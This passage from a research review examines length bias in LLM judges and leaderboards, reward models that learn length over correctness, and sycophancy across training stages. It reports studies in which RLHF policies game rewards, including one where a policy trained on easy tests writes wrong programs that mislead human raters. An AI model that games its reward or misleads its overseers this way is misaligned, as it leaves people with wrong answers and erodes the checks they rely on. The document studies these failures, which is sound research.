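Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measured it with conditional entropy, which estimates how much the text adds given the instruction, and found that it rises with length.

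To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions in various ways and then judge the answers. Answers repeated three times, which were longer but contained no more information, usually lost to the originals. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and ordinary ones more often than concise ones. GPT-4's preference for length therefore seems to be largely a preference for content, though it can favor content that nobody needs. In one case, GPT-4 preferred a model's answer of some 600 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a much shorter one.

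Hu and colleagues then compared length-controlled win rates with people's choices. They also built an alternative, AdapAlpaca, which changes the baseline answer instead of correcting the result. For each instruction, it has five baseline answers from GPT-4, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and uses the one whose band matches the length of the tested answer. The table shows GPT-4's win rates when it followed different instructions.

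| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, usual baseline | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | People, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Dubois and colleagues wanted the length-controlled win rate to estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long. The last column comes closer to that than the first, where people saw answers of different lengths. Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it is far from people's choices in the first column, while the raw win rate is close to them, but that is the wrong comparison for judging the correction. The length-controlled rates differ from the last column by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 percentage points, and from the first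 by 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3.

The error of 9.5 points is still a problem. People preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers to baseline answers of similar length, but the length-controlled rate put the two roughly level. The detailed answers were both longer and better, and the regression seems to have attributed some of the improvement to length. Comparing answers of similar length is also imperfect, because two answers in the same band can differ by almost 200 words, and a new baseline answer may differ from the old one in more than length.

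People's preference for these answers also fell from 66.7% to 58.9% when the baseline was of similar length, so roughly half of the advantage over an even split depended on the difference in length. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with lawyers, the estimated share was about two thirds, with a wide margin of error.

Whether a ranking should remove the value of extra information depends on its purpose. Dubois and colleagues treat length as one way a model influences the judge, and they list the wish to compare models at equal length as a simplifying assumption. The raw ranking may better serve a user who wants the most informative answer, but a developer who wants to know whether a new model has improved in ways other than writing more needs the corrected one. Hu and colleagues share the developer's aim, since AdapAlpaca also compares answers of similar length, and disagree with Dubois and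 colleagues only about the method. LMSYS argues for seeing both rankings, so that readers can judge the effects of style and content separately.

Some apparent progress remains after correcting for length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after training with DPO. In the largest model, DPO raised the average answer length from 184 to 267 words and the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 percentage points. Against baselines of similar length, the gain was still 7.0 points. For the two smaller models, the gain fell from 6.5 to 5.1 points in one and from 4.7 to 3.2 in the other. GPT-4 was again the judge, so the remaining gains show that it preferred the DPO models' answers for more than their length, but they don't measure whether the answers became more accurate.

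### Features that the correction leaves out

A regression controls only for the features researchers put into it, so they have to decide which features count as style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), which ranks models by the choices of people using the company's chat application, controls for length, the number of formatting elements and the time an answer takes to load. In the raw data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties making up part of the rest.

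Users also tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but notes that a feature missing from the regression could also explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. Yet in Scale AI's data, reasoning versions did better than faster ones on difficult prompts. If the extra time produced better answers, controlling for it removed some of the benefit of reasoning from the ranking.

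The choice of which features to control for can also move rankings in opposite directions. OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text, and controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth place to fifth. With all three controls, it was ninth again. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, fell from first place to fourth.

Defenders of these corrections reply that researchers can add a control for any feature they can measure, as both Dubois and colleagues and LMSYS point out. Arena has done this several times. It added a control for sentiment after recent models began to seem more emotionally expressive. In May 2026 it started counting votes from ordinary conversations in which it had replaced one model's reply with a choice between two. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company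 as the model that wrote the earlier replies, so it added a term to the regression for each effect.

Adding features can make a weak preference for correct answers easier to see. Suppose one model always gives the right year for the Swedish changeover and writes long answers 20% of the time, while another always gives the wrong year and writes long answers 80% of the time. Voters behave like the raters in the worked example and check the year one time in ten. When they don't check, they choose the longer answer 70% of the time, or pick at random if the lengths are equal. The accurate model wins about 44% of all votes, so the raw ranking puts it second. When the answers are equally long, it wins 55% of the time, so a ranking that controls for length should put it first.

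If nobody checks the year, however, the accurate model wins 38% of all votes and exactly half of those between equally long answers. Controlling for length then stops the ranking from favouring the inaccurate model, but it can't put the accurate one ahead, because the votes contain no information about which model was right. A style-controlled score, sometimes described as a measure of substance, measures everything besides the controlled style features that voters acted on, which may include a confident tone or agreement with the user. Measuring accuracy requires another source of information. Arena moved in this direction in October 2026 with an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as false attribution in sessions where models carry out tasks.

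### The votes stay the same

Correcting a ranking doesn't correct the preference data behind it. If a voter picked a long answer with a wrong date, the record still lists that answer as the winner. Researchers estimate the correction's coefficients afterwards and use them to calculate the models' scores. A developer who trains a reward model on the recorded winners therefore teaches it the voters' full preference for length, even if the leaderboard based on the same votes controls for style.

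Developers get data from these sites. LMArena's example code loads a public dataset that names the two models and the winner of each comparison. LMArena also shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models, under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025). The policy contains nothing about correcting this data for style.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could apply the same kind of correction to the rewards used in RLHF, though they did not test this. A corrected leaderboard may still help indirectly, because developers who use style-controlled scores to choose which model to release gain less from picking the one that writes the most. But a policy trained on the uncorrected votes still gets a higher reward for longer answers.

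## What policies learn when trained on these rewards

According to the formula for the optimal policy, a policy trained on uncorrected preferences should drift towards whatever raters noticed. In practice, training stops short of that optimum, starts from a model with existing tendencies, and uses a reward model that has learned only part of what the labels contain. Researchers have therefore tested the prediction by training policies on such rewards and comparing them with the same models before training.

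### How much of the reward gain came with length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues studied how training on these rewards affects the length of a policy's answers. Their policies were Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and language models rather than people judged the answers, so the results reflect an early stage of the method. They trained with PPO using three sets of preferences. WebGPT has about 19,600 human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of technical answers, in which the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies and no raters. A model wrote both replies in each pair under different instructions. For example, it was asked to be unhelpful when writing the reply that counts as rejected.

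Training lengthened the answers on all three datasets. The average went from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 59 to 94 on RLCD, and from 203 to 257 on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training. Rewards rose too. To find out how much of that rise came with the extra length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated

G = Σ w_b · (after_b − before_b)

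where before_b and after_b are the average rewards in bin b before and after training, and w_b is the share of all answers that fall into the bin. G is the reward gained by answers of unchanged length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a model's answers are short, with an average reward of 0, and 20% are long, with an average reward of 1. The overall average is 0.2. After training, 80% of the answers are long, and the average reward for each length is 0.1 higher, so the overall average is 0.9. Only 0.1 of the 0.7 gain, or about 14%, came from higher rewards at a given length. The rest came from writing more long answers.

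The table gives the actual figures. The last column comes from a second set of runs with a KL penalty three times as strong.

| Preferences | Total reward gain | Gain within bins | Share within bins | Share with stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% | 15% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% | 19% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% | 57% |

The 2% for WebGPT is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. Trained answers there were more than twice as long as untrained ones, so few bins had enough of both to compare them well. Singhal and colleagues therefore added the runs with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, though the total gain was only 0.20. With either penalty, most of the gain came from moving to longer answers.

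Like the length-controlled rankings, this analysis can't separate padding from useful information. It also concerns the reward rather than answer quality, so it doesn't show whether the longer answers were better.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next dropped the learned reward and trained policies on

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

where len(y) is the answer's length in tokens and L is a target, set at 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. The reward is 1 at the target and falls equally fast on either side of it. On WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens and one of 234 tokens both score 0.5.

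Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared the resulting policies with the fine-tuned model from which training had started. The table gives win rates against that model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| Length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
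| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

Each win rate is based on 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the first two rows are effectively tied. On this test, a reward that could not distinguish a right date from a wrong one did as well as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

The bottom two rows are evidence that the judges were responding to more than length. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight untrained answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made the answers much longer and erased nearly all of the policy's advantage. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive text, which the reference policy would rarely write, so the policy had to reach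 the target length with more descriptive answers. Training for length alone seems to have added some content, though nobody checked whether that content was true.

Some of the length that the learned reward encouraged added little even for these judges. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards during training cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers to the standard policy's 49% of the time. Rescaling did more harm elsewhere, with its win rate falling to 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD. None of Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO stopped answers from growing, and all of them lowered the final reward. When they subtracted a penalty for length or left long answers out of the updates, the reward often did not rise at all.

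### What the reward models had learned

This suggested that the reward models were the cause. For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers and measured how closely the scores followed length. They also trained new reward models on data they had balanced by removing pairs until, at each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost.

| Measure | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
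|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 80% | 70% |
| Correlation of its scores with length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy after balancing | 52.6% | 73.1% | 61.9% |
| Correlation after balancing | −0.13 | 0.62 | −0.09 |

On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Both can be true because correlation measures how consistently scores rise with length, not how steeply. A reward model that has learned a slight preference for length and little else will still have a high correlation. WebGPT's reward model fits that description, since it was less than six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

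The reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, when the length difference was balanced out. Part of the drop may come from the method, because balancing discards data, and a model that ignores length does worse on any test pairs where the longer answer is still more often preferred. Even so, the reward model had learned very little besides length from the human comparisons, so the policy would have learned hardly anything from the raters' other reasons, including any errors they had caught.

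Stack gave a more encouraging result. After balancing, the reward model still predicted 61.9% of preferences, and the policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the untrained model (148 tokens against 203). The judges preferred its answers to the standard policy's in 57% of comparisons. The upvotes therefore contained useful information that the ordinary reward model had not used because it relied on length. Balancing worked less well on RLCD, where the scores still followed length almost as closely as before and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons with the standard one. On WebGPT, training on the balanced reward failed.

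Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. They infer that reward models learn to favor length from a small set of easy pairs and then apply that preference to the rest. As noted above, length is easier to learn from limited data than correctness, and WebGPT's reward model learned to favor it even though raters did so only weakly.

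Length plays a smaller role in later runs. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of Tülu 2 models, DPO still lengthened the answers, but most of the gain in win rate remained when they were compared with baseline answers of similar length. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2023 results because it reflects a GPT-4 judge's choices rather than the reward used in training.

### Errors that raters accepted

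None of these experiments measured whether training made answers more accurate. Wen and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers so that they could compare accuracy with raters' judgments. In the reading task, a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the problem's tests. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

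Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task with PPO, using three rewards. Two were for reading, one from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of arguments about the reading passages and the other from a reward model fitted to about 38,700 votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements of programs to fit a third reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated the raters in their pilot study. The rule gave the full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its rewards correlated with individual raters' judgements almost as well as raters' judgements correlated with one another (0.59 and 0.63), and better than correctness did (0.49).

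Thirty-five new raters for reading and ten for programming then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Each task had 250 questions, and raters earned more for correct verdicts. The answers' actual correctness hardly changed under any of the three rewards. The table shows how the raters' verdicts changed.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
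|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. The programming result comes from just ten raters, nine of whom made more mistakes after the model was trained (p = 0.049).

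Raters worked at least as hard on the trained model's outputs as on the original model's. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions again. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less. The reward, rather than PPO itself, therefore seems to have caused most of the effect.

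The programming task is closer to the Swedish date example because programmers could run any test they liked. In the long passages, there were many errors that raters could not check for. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but passed every test the rater thought of. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to follow and relied more on their own tests.

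The reward in the programming task, however, was the researchers' own summary of what raters check. The experiment shows that a policy rewarded for passing easy tests can learn to satisfy people who run easy tests, but not that a reward model fitted to raters' actual choices would have missed the same errors. Some of those raters would have caught some of the errors, and in the worked example even a tenth of raters made a considerable difference under strong optimisation.

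### Bugs in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on Wen and colleagues' work. While rerunning the code, they noticed that each policy they trained gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues searched the code for an explanation and found what they regard as major bugs.

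In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the passage, so it had little to go on except how plausible the argument sounded. The policy received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether this shortened text was enough to settle the question, and it answered no in 86–88% of cases. In those cases, the policy could do little more than guess and argue well for its guess.

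The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward based on general human preferences. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer text. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%.

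They attribute the original decline entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs contradicts this. When they removed the passages again but kept the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Changing the model, the instructions, or both was therefore enough to stop the decline. They did not test the two changes separately, and each run took about three days on eight large processors. The comparison does show that the missing passages account for most of the difference between guessing and 72% accuracy.

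They also ran no study with people, so the corrected run doesn't show whether raters would accept more of the policy's errors. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still give more convincing arguments when it is wrong. But the corrected run does remove the evidence that raters would accept more of its errors, at least for this set-up. The other reading set-up had the same faults, and nobody has published a corrected run of it or of the programming task.

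According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. It argued that real raters have limited time and information, and that the judges in an earlier experiment on the same passages had not read them in full either. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, such as a check on whether quotations were genuine, and that the published paper never mentions the restriction. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily assume the list was abbreviated. Wen's team adds that it never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive anyone, and it stands by describing the effect as unintended.

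The disagreement is partly about the word "standard". Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as ordinary RLHF that unintentionally produces misleading answers, but a developer whose reward model received no passage would normally want to fix that before training. Because of this fault, the reading task accidentally demonstrates the derivation above. The reward could not depend on the right answer, accuracy did not change, and training changed how the answers sounded. But the information was missing because of the code, not because raters neglected it, so the result is little evidence of how raters' habits affect a policy.

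The corrected run may also illustrate the exception to that derivation. Its reward model was trained on people's preferences between answers, and there is no sign that anyone had compared right and wrong answers to these questions. When the reward model was given the passage, it still rewarded right answers often enough to raise accuracy by 23 points, plausibly because the underlying language model could already recognise which argument fitted a passage.

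The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running the programs, so no reward model lacked information it needed, and most problem descriptions were intact. But it still involves only ten raters and a reward the researchers wrote themselves. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They call this clearly true in theory and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback, but they think the effects reported in this experiment are probably much too large.

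### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Sharma and colleagues had already found some sycophancy in models before reinforcement learning began, although the usual account is that RLHF teaches it because people prefer answers that agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

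They gave every version three tests. In SycEval, the model answers maths and medical questions, then a simulated user insists on a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the percentage of challenges that make the model abandon a right answer for a wrong one. In the Perez test, named after its first author, the prompt describes a user with certain opinions on politics, philosophy or language research. The score is how often the model agrees with the user, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice, and its score averages several rates, such as how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

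| Test | Model | Pre-trained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
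| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, and the average change over all nine was an increase of only 0.3 points. The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training, so most of their sycophancy was present before any preference data was used.

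On SycEval, the test closest to a user who insists on 1963, preference training made two of the three models less likely to give up right answers. Scores were near 50% and had plenty of room to move either way, so these decreases are good evidence that preference training need not teach a model to abandon facts under pressure. They fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that three public reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

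The Perez scores are harder to interpret because they started so high. Tülu 3 rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, which about doubled its odds of siding with the user. The same change in odds would take a model from 50% to 67%. The covariance formula implies that a reward favouring agreement has little visible effect on a policy that already agrees nearly all the time, so SmolLM3's unchanged score of 91.8% doesn't establish that its preference data were neutral.

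Averages also hide some large changes. When users described a conflict in which other people had judged them to be at fault, preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's answers that validated their feelings from 74.0% to 87.6%. The share that avoided direct guidance rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, but the share that accepted the user's account fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. The ELEPHANT average in the table includes only the first of these three rates. Preference training seems to have made this model gentler and somewhat more willing to question what it was told, and a single sycophancy score can't show both.

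### Agreement in the training data

Yang, Zehr and colleagues also examined the data used at each stage. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activations when it gave the answer that matched a user's opinion and when it gave the other answer. This difference defines a direction, and they measured how far each training example pointed along it. Fine-tuning and preference-training examples scored about equally on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets.

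This measure is not presented as proof of causation. Adding the direction to a model's activations made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but hardly affected OLMo 3. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may pick up a warm tone along with agreement.

In the same measurements, preferred answers scored higher on this direction than rejected ones in all three families, which supports the usual account. This fits the modest association between agreement and winning that Sharma and colleagues and the Meta researchers found in human choices. The preference data did push models towards agreement, although on several tests other things they learned from the same data evidently had a stronger effect.

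Fine-tuning may have passed on raters' preferences. Developers took many of the example answers from larger commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned from raters to flatter, a small model that imitates them would pick up the habit during fine-tuning, and a comparison of stages would make fine-tuning look like the source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this, because the larger models' training data are secret. Language models also now often supply the labels for the preference stage, and if they did so here, we can learn little about human raters from that stage.

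Reinforcement learning can increase agreement even when its rewards don't come from human preferences. The largest late rise in the table, from 81.8% to 93.5% on OLMo 3's Perez score, came in a final stage of training on verifiable rewards, where programs rather than people check whether an answer is right.

The study did not measure any reward directly, so it doesn't show which way a particular reward model would push a policy. Small changes in these models don't show that a reward favouring flattery is harmless, since it could do considerable damage to a model that started out more candid. Removing the bias from the preference labels would leave most of the sycophancy in models like these three, because they had it before those labels were used.

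## Getting raters to act on what they could check

If reward models miss errors because raters don't look for them, getting raters to look should change which answers they choose. Reward models fitted to those choices should then score correct answers higher, and policies trained on those scores should be right more often. There is good evidence that helping raters changes their judgements, and some evidence that checking improves reward models. But none of the studies below labels the same answers with and without checking and then trains a policy on each set of labels.

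### Showing raters possible errors

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write critiques, each pointing out a flaw in an answer (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). The answers were short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Raters listed every flaw they could find, either unaided or while shown up to eight of the model's critiques. They could read the passage and had no time limit, though they were instructed to read only as much of it as they needed.

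Writers planted a flaw in some of the summaries and tried to make it hard to spot. Unaided raters found it 27% of the time, and raters with critiques found it 45%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The passages had at most 3,840 tokens, which take about 12 minutes to read, so unaided raters could probably have found many of the flaws they missed. Critiques hardly changed how long raters took. They seem to have helped mainly by giving raters something specific to check, which the rater of the Swedish answer lacked.

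Raters could also have accepted false critiques. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 73% of unassisted raters' criticisms valid and 71% of assisted raters', so the two groups were about equally reliable. Assisted raters listed more flaws, however. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

With the model's critiques, raters found flaws in 78% of its own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. It isn't clear how this would affect choices between two answers, since the label stays the same if critiques lower both ratings equally. Saunders and colleagues first tried a task based on comparisons but found it harder to work with. Most of the critiques were about something a summary had left out. Raters who act on them may come to prefer longer summaries, which could strengthen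 length bias.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on code from ChatGPT's training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, and other contractors reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. People may not check everything they could, even with plenty of time and the right tools.

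CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs because it had trained mostly on similar ones. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for those bugs, but only 63% of the time for errors a model had made by itself.

When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, their reviews were more thorough than unaided ones. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than unaided reviews, so the contractors missed some of CriticGPT's mistakes.

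McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT look for problems in answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless." When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led the reviewer to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, the downgraded answers would also make up 6% of the total.

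OpenAI's critics are now several generations old, and current models probably differ in how many errors they find and how many they invent. A critic can also help only with errors it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often tell that an answer was poor without being able to explain why, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models improved.

### Requiring raters to look things up

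Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on labels from annotators who had to use a search engine when a comparison involved fact-checking and have a language model run any code whose correctness mattered. The annotators could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final judgement themselves. They prioritized pairs that a language model had classified as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on.

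To isolate the effect of these rules, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three sets of pairs under different conditions. They added each set to the training data of a starting reward model and averaged the resulting model's scores on several public tests.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
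| Also guidance on what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

This is the most direct evidence here that checking improves a reward model. The three sets contained different pairs, but Liu and colleagues first confirmed that reward models trained on each set scored within 0.6 points of one another. The gain from unaided labels is smaller than 0.6 points, so it may not be real, but the 2.1-point increase from guidance to the full protocol is well above that.

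However, the full protocol combined search, code execution, advice from language models and detailed rules for each kind of task, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. A language model had already marked many of the objective answers correct or incorrect before the annotator read them. Some annotations took as little as ten seconds, which is too short to search for anything. Those labels may have been based on the language model's judgment, or on a difference that was obvious without checking.

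The improvement doesn't seem to come from language models' judgements alone, though. In a longer experiment, Liu and colleagues repeatedly filtered their data and retrained the reward model. After eight rounds, it scored 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 when only language models and the reward model did the filtering. But many of those language models couldn't search the web, so they too may have lacked a way to check.

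Liu and colleagues also compared new labels with those people had given the same pairs under the full protocol. On objective pairs, people matched the original label 81% of the time without language models and 87% of the time with them. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 77%. This pattern is encouraging because tools should matter most where there is a fact to check. It doesn't show that the labels became more accurate, because the original labels also came from people with tools, and any mistakes in the original labels would count as correct.

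Style influences the finished reward model much less than it did its predecessor. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored the better answer higher in 86.5% of these pairs, compared with 49.3% for the previous version of the same size. But the new model also learned from 26 million pairs, most of which people had never checked, while its predecessor learned from about 80,000, so the improvement can't be attributed to the annotators' checking alone.

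### What checking costs

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a test and a training set for Chinese reward models with 29 professional annotators, who could use any tools they needed to verify facts. Each annotator compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, which allowed about 12 minutes per set, or four minutes per pair of answers.

Two annotators judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement, discussing any differences. Two more teams then each rechecked 30% of the work before researchers validated it. The test's 17,600 comparisons come from 2,492 prompts with five sets of answers each. At 40 sets a day, the double annotation alone would take about 620 working days. At the same rate, 100,000 comparisons would take about 3,500 working days, or roughly 14 years of one person's work.

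Annotation for Skywork was cheaper, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. Verdicts prepared in advance by language models and the preference for objective pairs presumably saved a lot of time, but they also meant that annotators examined some answers less independently and labelled fewer ambiguous cases.

A smaller set of careful labels may still be better value than a larger set of less careful ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained one reward model on about 38,000 human comparisons and another on about 332,000 comparisons by GPT-4o. The model trained on human labels was more accurate on their own test, which favoured it because the test labels came from the same kind of annotation. It also did better on RewardBench, an English test built by other researchers (89.7% against 82.2%). Liu and colleagues similarly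 found that adding 12 million pairs with their original labels barely improved their reward model.

Even this protocol didn't remove the preference for length. The CHEEMS annotators tended to choose the longer answer when the length difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though neither tendency was strong. On average, their preferred answers were 2% longer than the rejected ones in the training set, compared with 16% for GPT-4o's choices, and slightly shorter in the test. These averages suggest that careful annotators can largely avoid rewarding length, but there was no comparison group of similar people working faster or without tools. The annotators were also allowed but not required to check facts, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

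### Removing inconsistent raters

Developers could instead keep the ordinary procedure and drop unreliable raters, which costs much less. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, which argues that human feedback often doesn't reflect stable preferences, show that dropping such raters can change the labels considerably. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and checked whether each person rated similar prompts similarly. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

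For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The inconsistent annotators were also more permissive, so their errors didn't cancel out. Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the rest. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

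Filtering changes the labels, but nobody has shown that it makes them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. The raters also rated prompts rather than choosing between answers.

Consistency is a poor guide to whether a rater checked anything. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, while one who usually does but occasionally opens a link and changes their mind looks less consistent, even though only the second rater's labels contain information about the facts. Filtering out raters who disagree with the majority could be worse. In the Swedish example, where three quarters of raters choose the long wrong answer, it would remove exactly the raters who had opened the link.

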